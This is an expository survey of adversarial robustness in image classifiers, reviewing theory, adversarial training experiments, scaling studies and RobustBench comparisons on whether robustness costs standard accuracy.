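*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a general reason why labels are not always necessary. It splits robust risk into two parts, which measure ordinary accuracy and whether answers stay the same under attack. The second part can be checked without knowing the correct answers. In their analysis, a learner with enough unlabelled data needs hardly more labelled examples for robustness than for standard accuracy.

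### How large a smooth model must be

A model may also be too small to fit its training data robustly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A low L means that small changes have small effects. For a model with p parameters (adjustable numbers) and n training examples with d features each, they proved that

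L ≥ constant × √(nd / p),

ignoring logarithmic factors, if the model fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. About n parameters are typically enough to fit n examples, but L is then at least of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof rests on a property called isoperimetry. When data are spread out in many dimensions in certain regular ways, as on the surface of a sphere, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all points. A single function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about a

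e^(−nd/L²)

chance of matching n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law. The required size is also nearly sufficient, because n(d + 1) parameters can store the whole training set, and a function with a smooth bump at each stored input fits all the labels.

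Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In earlier experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters, if MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

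The law assumes isoperimetry, noisy labels and parameters of limited size. Without isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker bound √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows that, up to a logarithmic factor, the law holds for two-layer networks without the limit on parameter size. Deeper networks do need the limit, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law. Bubeck and Sellke worked mainly with numerical predictions, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the requirement of about nd parameters to classifiers.

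The law concerns how closely a model fits its training data, including the noise, not how accurate it is on new inputs. A small model could be smooth and accurate if it learned the underlying pattern and ignored the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early may avoid the law's conclusion in this way. The result therefore gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, but does not prove that small ones must trade accuracy for robustness.

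### When finding the robust rule takes too much computation

Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding a robust rule may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this can happen for statistical query algorithms, which use approximate averages of functions over the data distribution instead of individual examples. Much of machine learning can work this way, including gradient descent, which adjusts a network using averages over many examples.

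They constructed a two-label task in which a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. According to Min and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of queries needed grows polynomially with the number of features d for an ordinary classifier and exponentially for a robust one. If the numbers were d² and 2^d, for example, a task with 100 features would take 10,000 queries for ordinary learning and about 10³⁰ for robust learning.

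The barrier does not apply to algorithms that exploit the exact details of individual examples, and the task is artificial. Nobody has shown that robust rules for classifying photographs are hidden in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert found that longer training on the same images improved certified robust accuracy much less than adding images did, and that the improvement levelled off. For networks and datasets of that size, the amount of data seems to limit robust accuracy more than training time does.

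## Experiments that train image classifiers against attack

Mathematical models show how robustness could reduce accuracy, but researchers have to train networks to measure how much accuracy drops on real images. Most of these experiments use adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training usually finds the hardest allowed change to an image by projected gradient descent (PGD). This search relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of slightly raising each colour value in the image. For an image x with label y, the program

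1. adds a small random change δ that stays within the budget,
2. calculates the gradient of the loss at x + δ,
3. moves every colour value by a step of size α in whichever direction increases the loss,
4. cuts back any change that has gone beyond the budget,
5. returns to the gradient calculation, typically until it has taken ten steps.

One round of this search amounts to

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L(f(x + δ), y))),

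where "clip" limits each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. This is the projection that gives the method its name. Take ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and suppose that a brighter value always increases the loss. A colour value that starts 3/255 above its original level moves to 5/255 and then 7/255 above it. The next step would reach 9/255, so the program cuts it back to 8/255.

After the search, the program treats δ as fixed and updates the network's weights w to reduce the loss:

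w ← w − η × (average gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to w).

The average covers a small batch of images, and η sets the size of the update. Every batch needs a new search, because the best attack depends on the current weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each round of training with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

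A search with a single large step takes much less computation, but it can fail abruptly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network's accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse to nearly zero within a few passes through the training data. Its standard accuracy does not fall, and its accuracy against the single-step attack may even rise above its standard accuracy. Testing the collapsed network only with the single-step attack would therefore wrongly suggest that it had become robust without losing standard accuracy. Such a network has adapted to one step size, and in the paper's example it withstood a step of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255. The paper's remedy is to vary the step size during training.

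### One coefficient that trades accuracy for robustness

Zhang and colleagues turned their division of robust error into standard error and boundary error into a training method called TRADES. It looks for the network that minimises

E[L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much an attacker's alteration changes the network's output, whether or not the original output was correct. Because the second term does not use the correct label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The coefficient 1/λ, which many later papers call β, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

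Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with different coefficients. They set the perturbation budget to 0.031, or about 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Coefficient 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
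| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Along this curve, the standard accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained rises from about 0.16 points between the first two rows to about 2.2 points between the last two. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of coefficients raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

If the training program could find a network that minimised both terms, changing the coefficient would make no difference. The falling curve therefore shows that the program did not find such a network on CIFAR-10, though one may exist.

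### The same network at different budgets

A simpler way to vary robustness is to change the budget used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained five copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and tested each copy with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
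|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |

The five copies have the same design and the same training images, so the 11-point fall in standard accuracy is an effect of adversarial training itself. Training at 1/255 lowers standard accuracy by only 2 points and raises robust accuracy at 2/255 by 68 points. Training against a stronger attack than the network later faces is counterproductive. The network trained at 8/255 has lower standard accuracy than the one trained at 2/255, and also lower robust accuracy when the attacker's budget is 2/255.

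The loss in standard accuracy depends on the network and the task. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, lost 9.0 points as the budget rose from 0 to 8/255 and was also slightly more robust at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 lost almost 20 points.

Controlled training experiments of this kind identify what causes a loss of accuracy for a given network, dataset and method, but they cannot prove that the loss is inherent, because a different method or a larger dataset might remove it.

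Hou and Liu also built a single network that comes close to the best figure in each column, with 93.9% standard accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. However, the network takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features, so the two figures apparently come from different budget settings. The budget acts like the marker that distinguishes two data sources with conflicting labels. Someone who does not know whether an image has been altered has to choose one setting for both cases, and the two figures do not measure how accurate the network would be then.

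### How far data and computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out the main study of scale. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Image generators produced these pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. The researchers used TRADES with a coefficient of 5 and the usual budget of 8/255. They then fitted formulas to the results, much as developers of language models do to plan their training runs. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula is

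loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

The formulas helped the researchers use computation more efficiently. An earlier record-holding network with 267 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. Their best network was trained on 300 million different synthetic images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy.

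Both scores are far above those from early adversarial training. With the original 50,000 images, Raghunathan and colleagues obtained 87.3% standard and 45.8% robust accuracy. The networks and attacks differ, but the rise in both scores is strong evidence that limited resources caused much of the early loss in accuracy. Measuring the remaining loss would require training an ordinary network on the same 300 million images.

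Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with further scaling, robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve to up to a billion times more computation. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method. They conclude that progress will require better algorithms and network designs.

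Even if the plateau is real and limits robustness, it does not by itself imply a trade-off, because a network with 90% robust accuracy could have any standard accuracy from 90% to 100%.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the next record by modifying the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues, raising its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining it. The method calculates the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature over the training set. It then replaces values close to a feature's mean with the mean itself and leaves other values unchanged. These small deviations from the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. Standard accuracy hardly changed, at 93.6%. In Bunzel's comparison, which covers models published up to 2024, the modified network is still the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

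The method gained 2.1 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet, again with nearly unchanged standard accuracy. These gains suggest that adversarial training leaves some fragility that is unnecessary for accuracy. They may be overstated, however, because replacing values with a constant makes the gradient zero there, which can cause gradient-based attacks to fail even if the network is no safer. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier defences that hid their gradients and had only 0% to 15% robust accuracy once attackers worked around this. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, which reduces the risk of overestimating robustness but does not eliminate it.

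### Altered images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that their predicted plateau occurred because some attacks change what an image shows. To test this, they collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, classified the altered versions. The three people then classified the originals.

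On average, the people were right about 64% of the altered images. If they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network withstood, their accuracy on the full altered test set would be

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%,

which is close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the altered image seemed to show an object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

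The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence. The test was small, and all three people belonged to the team that designed it. The estimate also assumes that they would make no mistakes on the images they did not see. Some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack, because their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they got at least a tenth of the originals wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and these were difficult for the network, which misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 even without an attack.

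Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid images may therefore grow as networks become more robust, which would make the usual robust accuracy increasingly misleading.

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that even the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are about seven budgets apart. An attacker cannot turn a photograph of a horse into any of the dataset's photographs of dogs. But a picture can look like a dog without matching any of those photographs, so the distances between existing photographs do not measure how far a horse is from the nearest picture that people would call a dog. An attack can also shift all 3,072 colour values slightly in a coordinated pattern, which may be enough to change an outline in such a small picture.

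The misread images create a trade-off only if similar pictures occur naturally. Suppose an altered photograph of a horse looks just like some real photographs of dogs. A classifier that still answers "horse" will mislabel those dogs, so robustness reduces standard accuracy. This trade-off would be inherent as long as the original label counts as correct. If such pictures never occur naturally, a classifier could answer "horse" with no loss of standard accuracy, even though people would disagree. The human test does not show whether such pictures occur naturally.

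### Networks that see objects in noise

Most of the remaining failures are on valid images, so a large difference between networks and people still needs explaining. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for a geometric explanation in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one with no robust accuracy to the one trained by Bartoldson and colleagues.

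For each class, they studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. To sample this set for "cat", they began with random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% sure that it was looking at a cat. They then measured in how many directions the samples varied. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal components, the effective number of dimensions is

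(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3 dimensions, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only about 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

Real photographs of one class had about 10 dimensions by this measure. The corresponding set for an ordinary network had about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Across the 18 networks, the number fell as robust accuracy rose, but was still about 250 for the most robust ones. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, also fell as robustness increased.

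Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why attacks succeed. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move a photograph of a dog into the "cat" set. They derived this effect for sets shaped like ellipsoids, and measurements on the networks fitted the prediction, with lower-dimensional sets lying farther from a random image. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people, but some from the most robust networks were recognisable dogs, deer or horses, and these came from the sets with the fewest dimensions.

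The correlation does not prove that fewer dimensions make a network robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions, and adversarial training may lower it as a side effect. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the differences because it is much stricter for robust networks. They typically give their correct answers on CIFAR-10 a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give theirs more than 95%.

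The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people would still recognise a cat after faint noise had changed every colour value. The set of images they accept as cats is therefore larger than the set of cat photographs. Finally, the study relates the number of dimensions to robust accuracy, not standard accuracy. It gives a reason to think that current robust networks are far from ideal, but does not show that a better one would avoid losing accuracy on ordinary images.

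### Recent attempts to improve both measures

Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the part of the accuracy loss that comes from the training method. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that altering some training images at full strength seems to lower accuracy without making the network more robust. The researchers picked out the CIFAR-10 training images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the alterations to these images during training barely changed the final network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its standard accuracy. When the researchers weakened the alterations to the other images instead, robustness fell sharply.

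*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed how the network learns from each batch of images by combining three possible weight updates. The first reduces the loss on unaltered images, and the second reduces it on altered images. The third also reduces the loss on altered images, but the program calculates it after temporarily shifting the weights in a harmful direction, which is called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The program tries a small step along each update and measures how much more clearly the network then favours the correct labels of the altered images. It uses these measurements to combine the three updates, and it may subtract an update instead of adding it.

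The table compares the most balanced version of ExGrad with ordinary adversarial training and with AWP alone. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for the same networks. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | AWP | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
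| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 83.0% / 49.1% | 82.6% / 51.1% | 83.8% / 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 85.7% / 51.8% | 86.1% / 53.5% | 85.3% / 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.7% / 24.4% | 54.0% / 25.8% | 57.8% / 27.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 75.9% / 44.8% | 73.0% / 43.2% | 73.5% / 45.4% |

ExGrad's clearest improvement was on CIFAR-100, where it beat AWP by 3.8 points of standard accuracy and 1.8 points of robust accuracy. So at least that much of AWP's loss was avoidable with the same network and images, although ExGrad took about 45% more training time in a test on CIFAR-10. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, ExGrad's gain in robust accuracy over AWP was less than the variation between repeated runs. On ImageNet-100, ordinary adversarial training still had the highest standard accuracy. Ye and colleagues reported the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy on the test images, which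 probably makes all the robust scores somewhat too high.

Even the improved CIFAR-100 network is far less accurate than an ordinary one. In Hou and Liu's experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached 75.4% on that dataset, almost 18 points higher. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the gap is several times larger than ExGrad's gain.

ExGrad also revealed a conflict within single training steps. In almost every batch, the program subtracted the update for unaltered images. To study this, Ye and colleagues fixed that update's coefficient at several values. Lowering it from 0.1 to −0.2 raised robust accuracy under PGD from 55.5% to 57.4% and reduced standard accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2%. Changing the coefficient thus moves the network along a trade-off curve, much as changing the coefficient in TRADES does.

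Another approach starts with a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images and changes as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found that 5% of the parameters in such a network accounted for 67.7% of the gradient during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, retraining only these parameters gave 3.0 points more standard accuracy and 2.8 points more robust accuracy under PGD than LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. It also produced a slightly more robust network than retraining every parameter.

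The researchers infer that robustness is concentrated in a small part of the network. When they set the selected 5% of parameters to zero in an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7%. But standard accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced each score by only 3 or 4 points. The selected parameters are therefore important for both, and the experiment does not show that a network can store robustness separately from accuracy.

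### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Developers can combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one, as Bai and colleagues did in MixedNUTS, instead of training one network to be both robust and accurate. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison, MixedNUTS came closest to the best ordinary model's standard accuracy, with a gap of 4.27 points.

Such a mixture can take a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities. In this invented example, the image shows a dog, and the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. Each cell gives the probability of "dog", then "cat".

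| Image | Robust classifier | Ordinary classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40% / 45% | 98% / 1% | 63% / 27% |
| Altered, robust classifier confident | 85% / 5% | 1% / 99% | 51% / 43% |
| Altered, robust classifier hesitant | 50% / 20% | 1% / 99% | 30% / 52% |

On the unaltered image, the robust classifier is wrong by a small margin, and the ordinary classifier corrects the mistake. On the first altered image, the attack completely fools the ordinary classifier, but the robust classifier is confident enough that the mixture still gives the right answer. On the second altered image, the robust classifier is right but not confident enough, so the mixture gives the wrong answer.

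In general, let w be the robust classifier's weight and m the smallest lead that an attacker can leave the correct label in its probabilities. The worst the ordinary classifier can do is give a wrong label 100%, so the mixture is certain to withstand the attack if

m > (1 − w) / w.

With w = 0.6, the lead has to exceed 67 percentage points. A higher weight lowers this threshold but also makes it harder for the ordinary classifier to correct mistakes on unaltered images. A mixture therefore works best when the robust classifier is much more confident in its correct answers, even under attack, than in its wrong ones. Robust networks tend to give even their correct answers modest probabilities, so amplifying their large leads before mixing can help, at the risk of making some of their mistakes harder to correct.

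A good mixture can lose less standard accuracy than its robust member without giving up much robustness, although it has to run two networks on every image. If it beats every individual network of the same total size on both measures, the accuracy loss it removes was due to how people trained those networks. Robustness may not account for all of the remaining 4.27-point gap either, because the ordinary classifier in the mixture may be less accurate than the best one available.

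## Comparisons of published robust and ordinary models

Surveys of published models measure how much standard accuracy a developer currently gives up by choosing a robust classifier over an ordinary one. Unlike models trained in experiments that vary one thing at a time, published models also differ in size, design and training data, so the measured gap depends heavily on which ordinary model is used as the baseline.

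Most of the figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, but it was often unclear which defences worked. The leaderboard tests submitted models with AutoAttack and records a lower score if someone finds a better attack. It generally excludes models that behave randomly, hide their gradients or run an optimisation while classifying, because such defences often hinder the attack without making the model much safer.

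### The gap in four settings

For VanillaBench, Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of 186 robust models from the leaderboard with that of ordinary models. He took the ordinary models' scores from Papers with Code, a site that ranks published results, and from code libraries and the papers that introduced each network. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

| Setting | Robust models | Behind best ordinary model | Behind median ordinary model | Behind same or similar network | Behind exact same network |
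|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Bunzel found a matching ordinary network for 184 of the 186 models. In 94 cases the match was approximate, because nobody had published a score for an ordinary network with exactly the same design. The last column leaves these cases out, so it is based on only nine models in the second row and ten in the third.

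The averages combine very different models. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench includes a small five-layer network with mathematically guaranteed robustness and a standard accuracy of 44.73%, almost 55 points below the best ordinary model. It also includes four defences with less than 2% robust accuracy. One of them loses little standard accuracy, at 93.79%, but has only 0.26% robust accuracy.

The ten most robust models in each setting give a better idea of what strong protection costs. Here Bunzel compared them with ordinary models listed as using no extra training data:

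| Setting | Average standard accuracy of the ten | Behind best ordinary model | Behind median ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 93.8% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 74.9% | 21.2 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.9% | 13.1 | 4.6 |

On ImageNet, the 13.1-point gap to the best ordinary model is almost three times the gap to the median one, because the ordinary scores range from 38.1% to 91.0%. The top score belongs to CoCa, which learned from images paired with text, so its training data must have gone beyond ImageNet's labelled photographs. CoCa still appears to be classed as a model without extra data, since the best score is 91.0% whether or not models with extra data are excluded. Part of the gap may therefore reflect CoCa's larger training set.

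### How the baseline changes the answer

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) presents a CIFAR-10 network with a common design, WideResNet-28-10. RobustBench lists it with 92.44% standard accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. How much standard accuracy it appears to have lost depends on the ordinary model used as the baseline.

| Ordinary model used as baseline | Its standard accuracy | Apparent loss |
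|---|---|---|
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 7.1 points |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 6.5 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel's figure | 96.00% | 3.6 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench's own copy | 94.78% | 2.3 points |

For a company that could deploy any of these models, the relevant baseline is the 99.50% in the first row, the accuracy available without robustness. A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network needs to compare it with the same network given ordinary training. But the accuracies for that ordinary network in the last two rows differ by more than a point, presumably because the training recipes differed.

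Comparing the robust network with either copy does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the robust network also learned from 20 million synthetic images. Those images might have helped an ordinary network too, since Raghunathan and colleagues improved one by adding unlabelled images. Without extra images, the drop in accuracy can be much larger. Hou and Liu found a 9-point drop for the same design.

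This problem affects many of the strongest models because the leaderboard does not count synthetic images as extra data. Even the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images is listed as using no extra data. For ImageNet, Bunzel also chose ordinary networks trained with the original recipes over versions trained with improved ones. Both choices can make the matched comparison understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, whereas comparison with the best model on Papers with Code can overstate it.

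### Errors in the matched comparisons

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. Bunzel reports that the most robust network in that setting has 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the accuracy he reports for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

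Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench are or contain a WideResNet-70-16, which Bunzel matched to the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If he compared all nine with 95.34%, replacing that figure with 80.75% would reduce the average gap from 17.5 to about 14.0 points, close to the gap for the exact matches.

Two of the nine would then beat the ordinary network, with standard accuracies of 83.08% and 85.21%. Both mix a robust classifier with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does, and their robust accuracies are 41.80% and 38.72%. Each mixture is much larger than a WideResNet-28-10 and used extra data, so the comparison doesn't show that they gained robustness without losing standard accuracy. A fair baseline would be an ordinary model of the same total size trained on the same data.

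Bunzel also reports that a robust model slightly beat its matched baseline by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither result is good evidence that robustness improved accuracy. The CIFAR-10 gap is consistent with a comparison between a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, which has 95.74% standard accuracy, and a smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34%.

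The ImageNet winner in Bunzel's comparison is almost certainly an undefended ResNet-50 rather than a robust model. The list of 30 networks published by Croce and colleagues includes this network, with 76.52% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. The list's average standard accuracy matches Bunzel's figure of 73.12% only if this network is counted among the 30. Without it, the average is 73.01%, and the average gap between the listed networks and ordinary versions of the same networks grows from 8.5 to about 8.8 percentage points.

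A better attack has also changed the ranking by robustness. Bunzel used AutoAttack scores, which put networks modified with MeanSparse first in every setting. RobustBench now lists an attack that still works where MeanSparse hides the gradients. This attack lowers the modified CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the leaderboard also places the modified network below the original, at 42.25% compared with 42.66%. MeanSparse therefore seems to have added no robustness in these two cases. The accuracy gaps hardly change, because the original and modified networks have nearly the same standard accuracy.

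Some figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a reference accuracy of 93.58% for ordinary ImageNet models, which is higher than the best model's 91.00%. The averages in the tables match the leaderboard's listings, so the captions are probably wrong.

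### Present price and underlying cause

Even with these errors corrected, the survey shows a substantial loss in average-case performance. No robust model in any setting matched the best ordinary one, and the exact matches, which avoid the faulty CIFAR-100 baseline, still show average losses of 4 to 14 points. But comparing finished models cannot establish whether the gap comes from the task, limited data or the training method.

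Bunzel says the architecture-matched comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, but it would do so only if the data and training recipe also matched. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison on ImageNet in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, training a ResNet-50 with and without single-step attacks on the same schedule of 90 passes through the data. Standard accuracy was 75.84% for the ordinary network and 71.52% for the robust one. The 4.3-point loss is an effect of adversarial training, but the perturbation budget in training was only 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

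The ResNet-50 networks listed at the leaderboard's ImageNet budget of 4/255 lose more standard accuracy. One has 64.02% standard accuracy, 12.5 points below the undefended ResNet-50, and 34.96% robust accuracy. The larger loss is consistent with standard accuracy falling further when a network must withstand a stronger attacker, although the two robust networks were also trained differently.

Published models have improved in both standard and robust accuracy over time. On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' 2018 CIFAR-10 network has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network scores well above it on both. The leaderboard cannot show how much of the improvement came from more data, larger networks or better methods.

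In Bunzel's yearly averages for ImageNet, the gap between robust models and the best ordinary model of the time fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 12.4 points in 2019 to 6.3 in 2023, then rose to 8.1 in 2024. The yearly figures depend on which models researchers submitted, so the rise does not show that the trade-off worsened.

### Comparing ordinary models with each other

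In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary models with one another to test whether the more accurate ones are also more vulnerable to attack. They tested 18 ImageNet networks, none specially trained to resist attack, ranging from AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% standard accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%.

The researchers gave the attacker full access to each network. Strong attacks could make almost any image produce a randomly chosen wrong label, so success rates could not rank the networks. Su and colleagues instead measured how large a change the attacks needed. For the networks on the trade-off curve, the largest change to any colour value, as a share of the brightness range, was about

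0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate).

The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Halving the error rate lowers the required change by about 0.02. Su and colleagues concluded that higher accuracy generally comes with lower robustness.

Su and colleagues fitted their formula to only six of the 18 networks, which weakens it as evidence. They chose the six that lie on the trade-off curve, where more accurate networks are less robust by definition. A curve through them would show a trade-off even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across all 18. One small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, was about as accurate as AlexNet but among the most vulnerable. Within several network families, deeper versions were slightly more robust. The study found that a network's design affected its robustness more than its size did.

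More recent work on ordinary models suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It tested them on ImageNet photographs that had been altered without any knowledge of the models. The alterations included colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, noise and blur. The tests also included drawings and other artistic versions of the ImageNet classes.

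The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the alteration. Averaged over six categories of alteration, it fell as the number of training images grew:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images).

This gives a rate of about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. The rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 with a tenfold increase in model size. But large models usually had large training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the rate fell by only 0.46 points with tenfold more data and by 12.53 with tenfold larger models.

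The kind of data also seemed to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Models in the SigLIP family, trained on about 155 times as many images, came close to that rate but did not beat it. DINOv2 also differs from the other models in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of careful selection.

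Larger models and datasets usually also raise standard accuracy, so these results suggest that standard accuracy and robustness can improve together. The evidence is indirect, because Zimmerli and colleagues did not relate attack success to standard accuracy, and their measure excludes images that a model misclassified before the attack.

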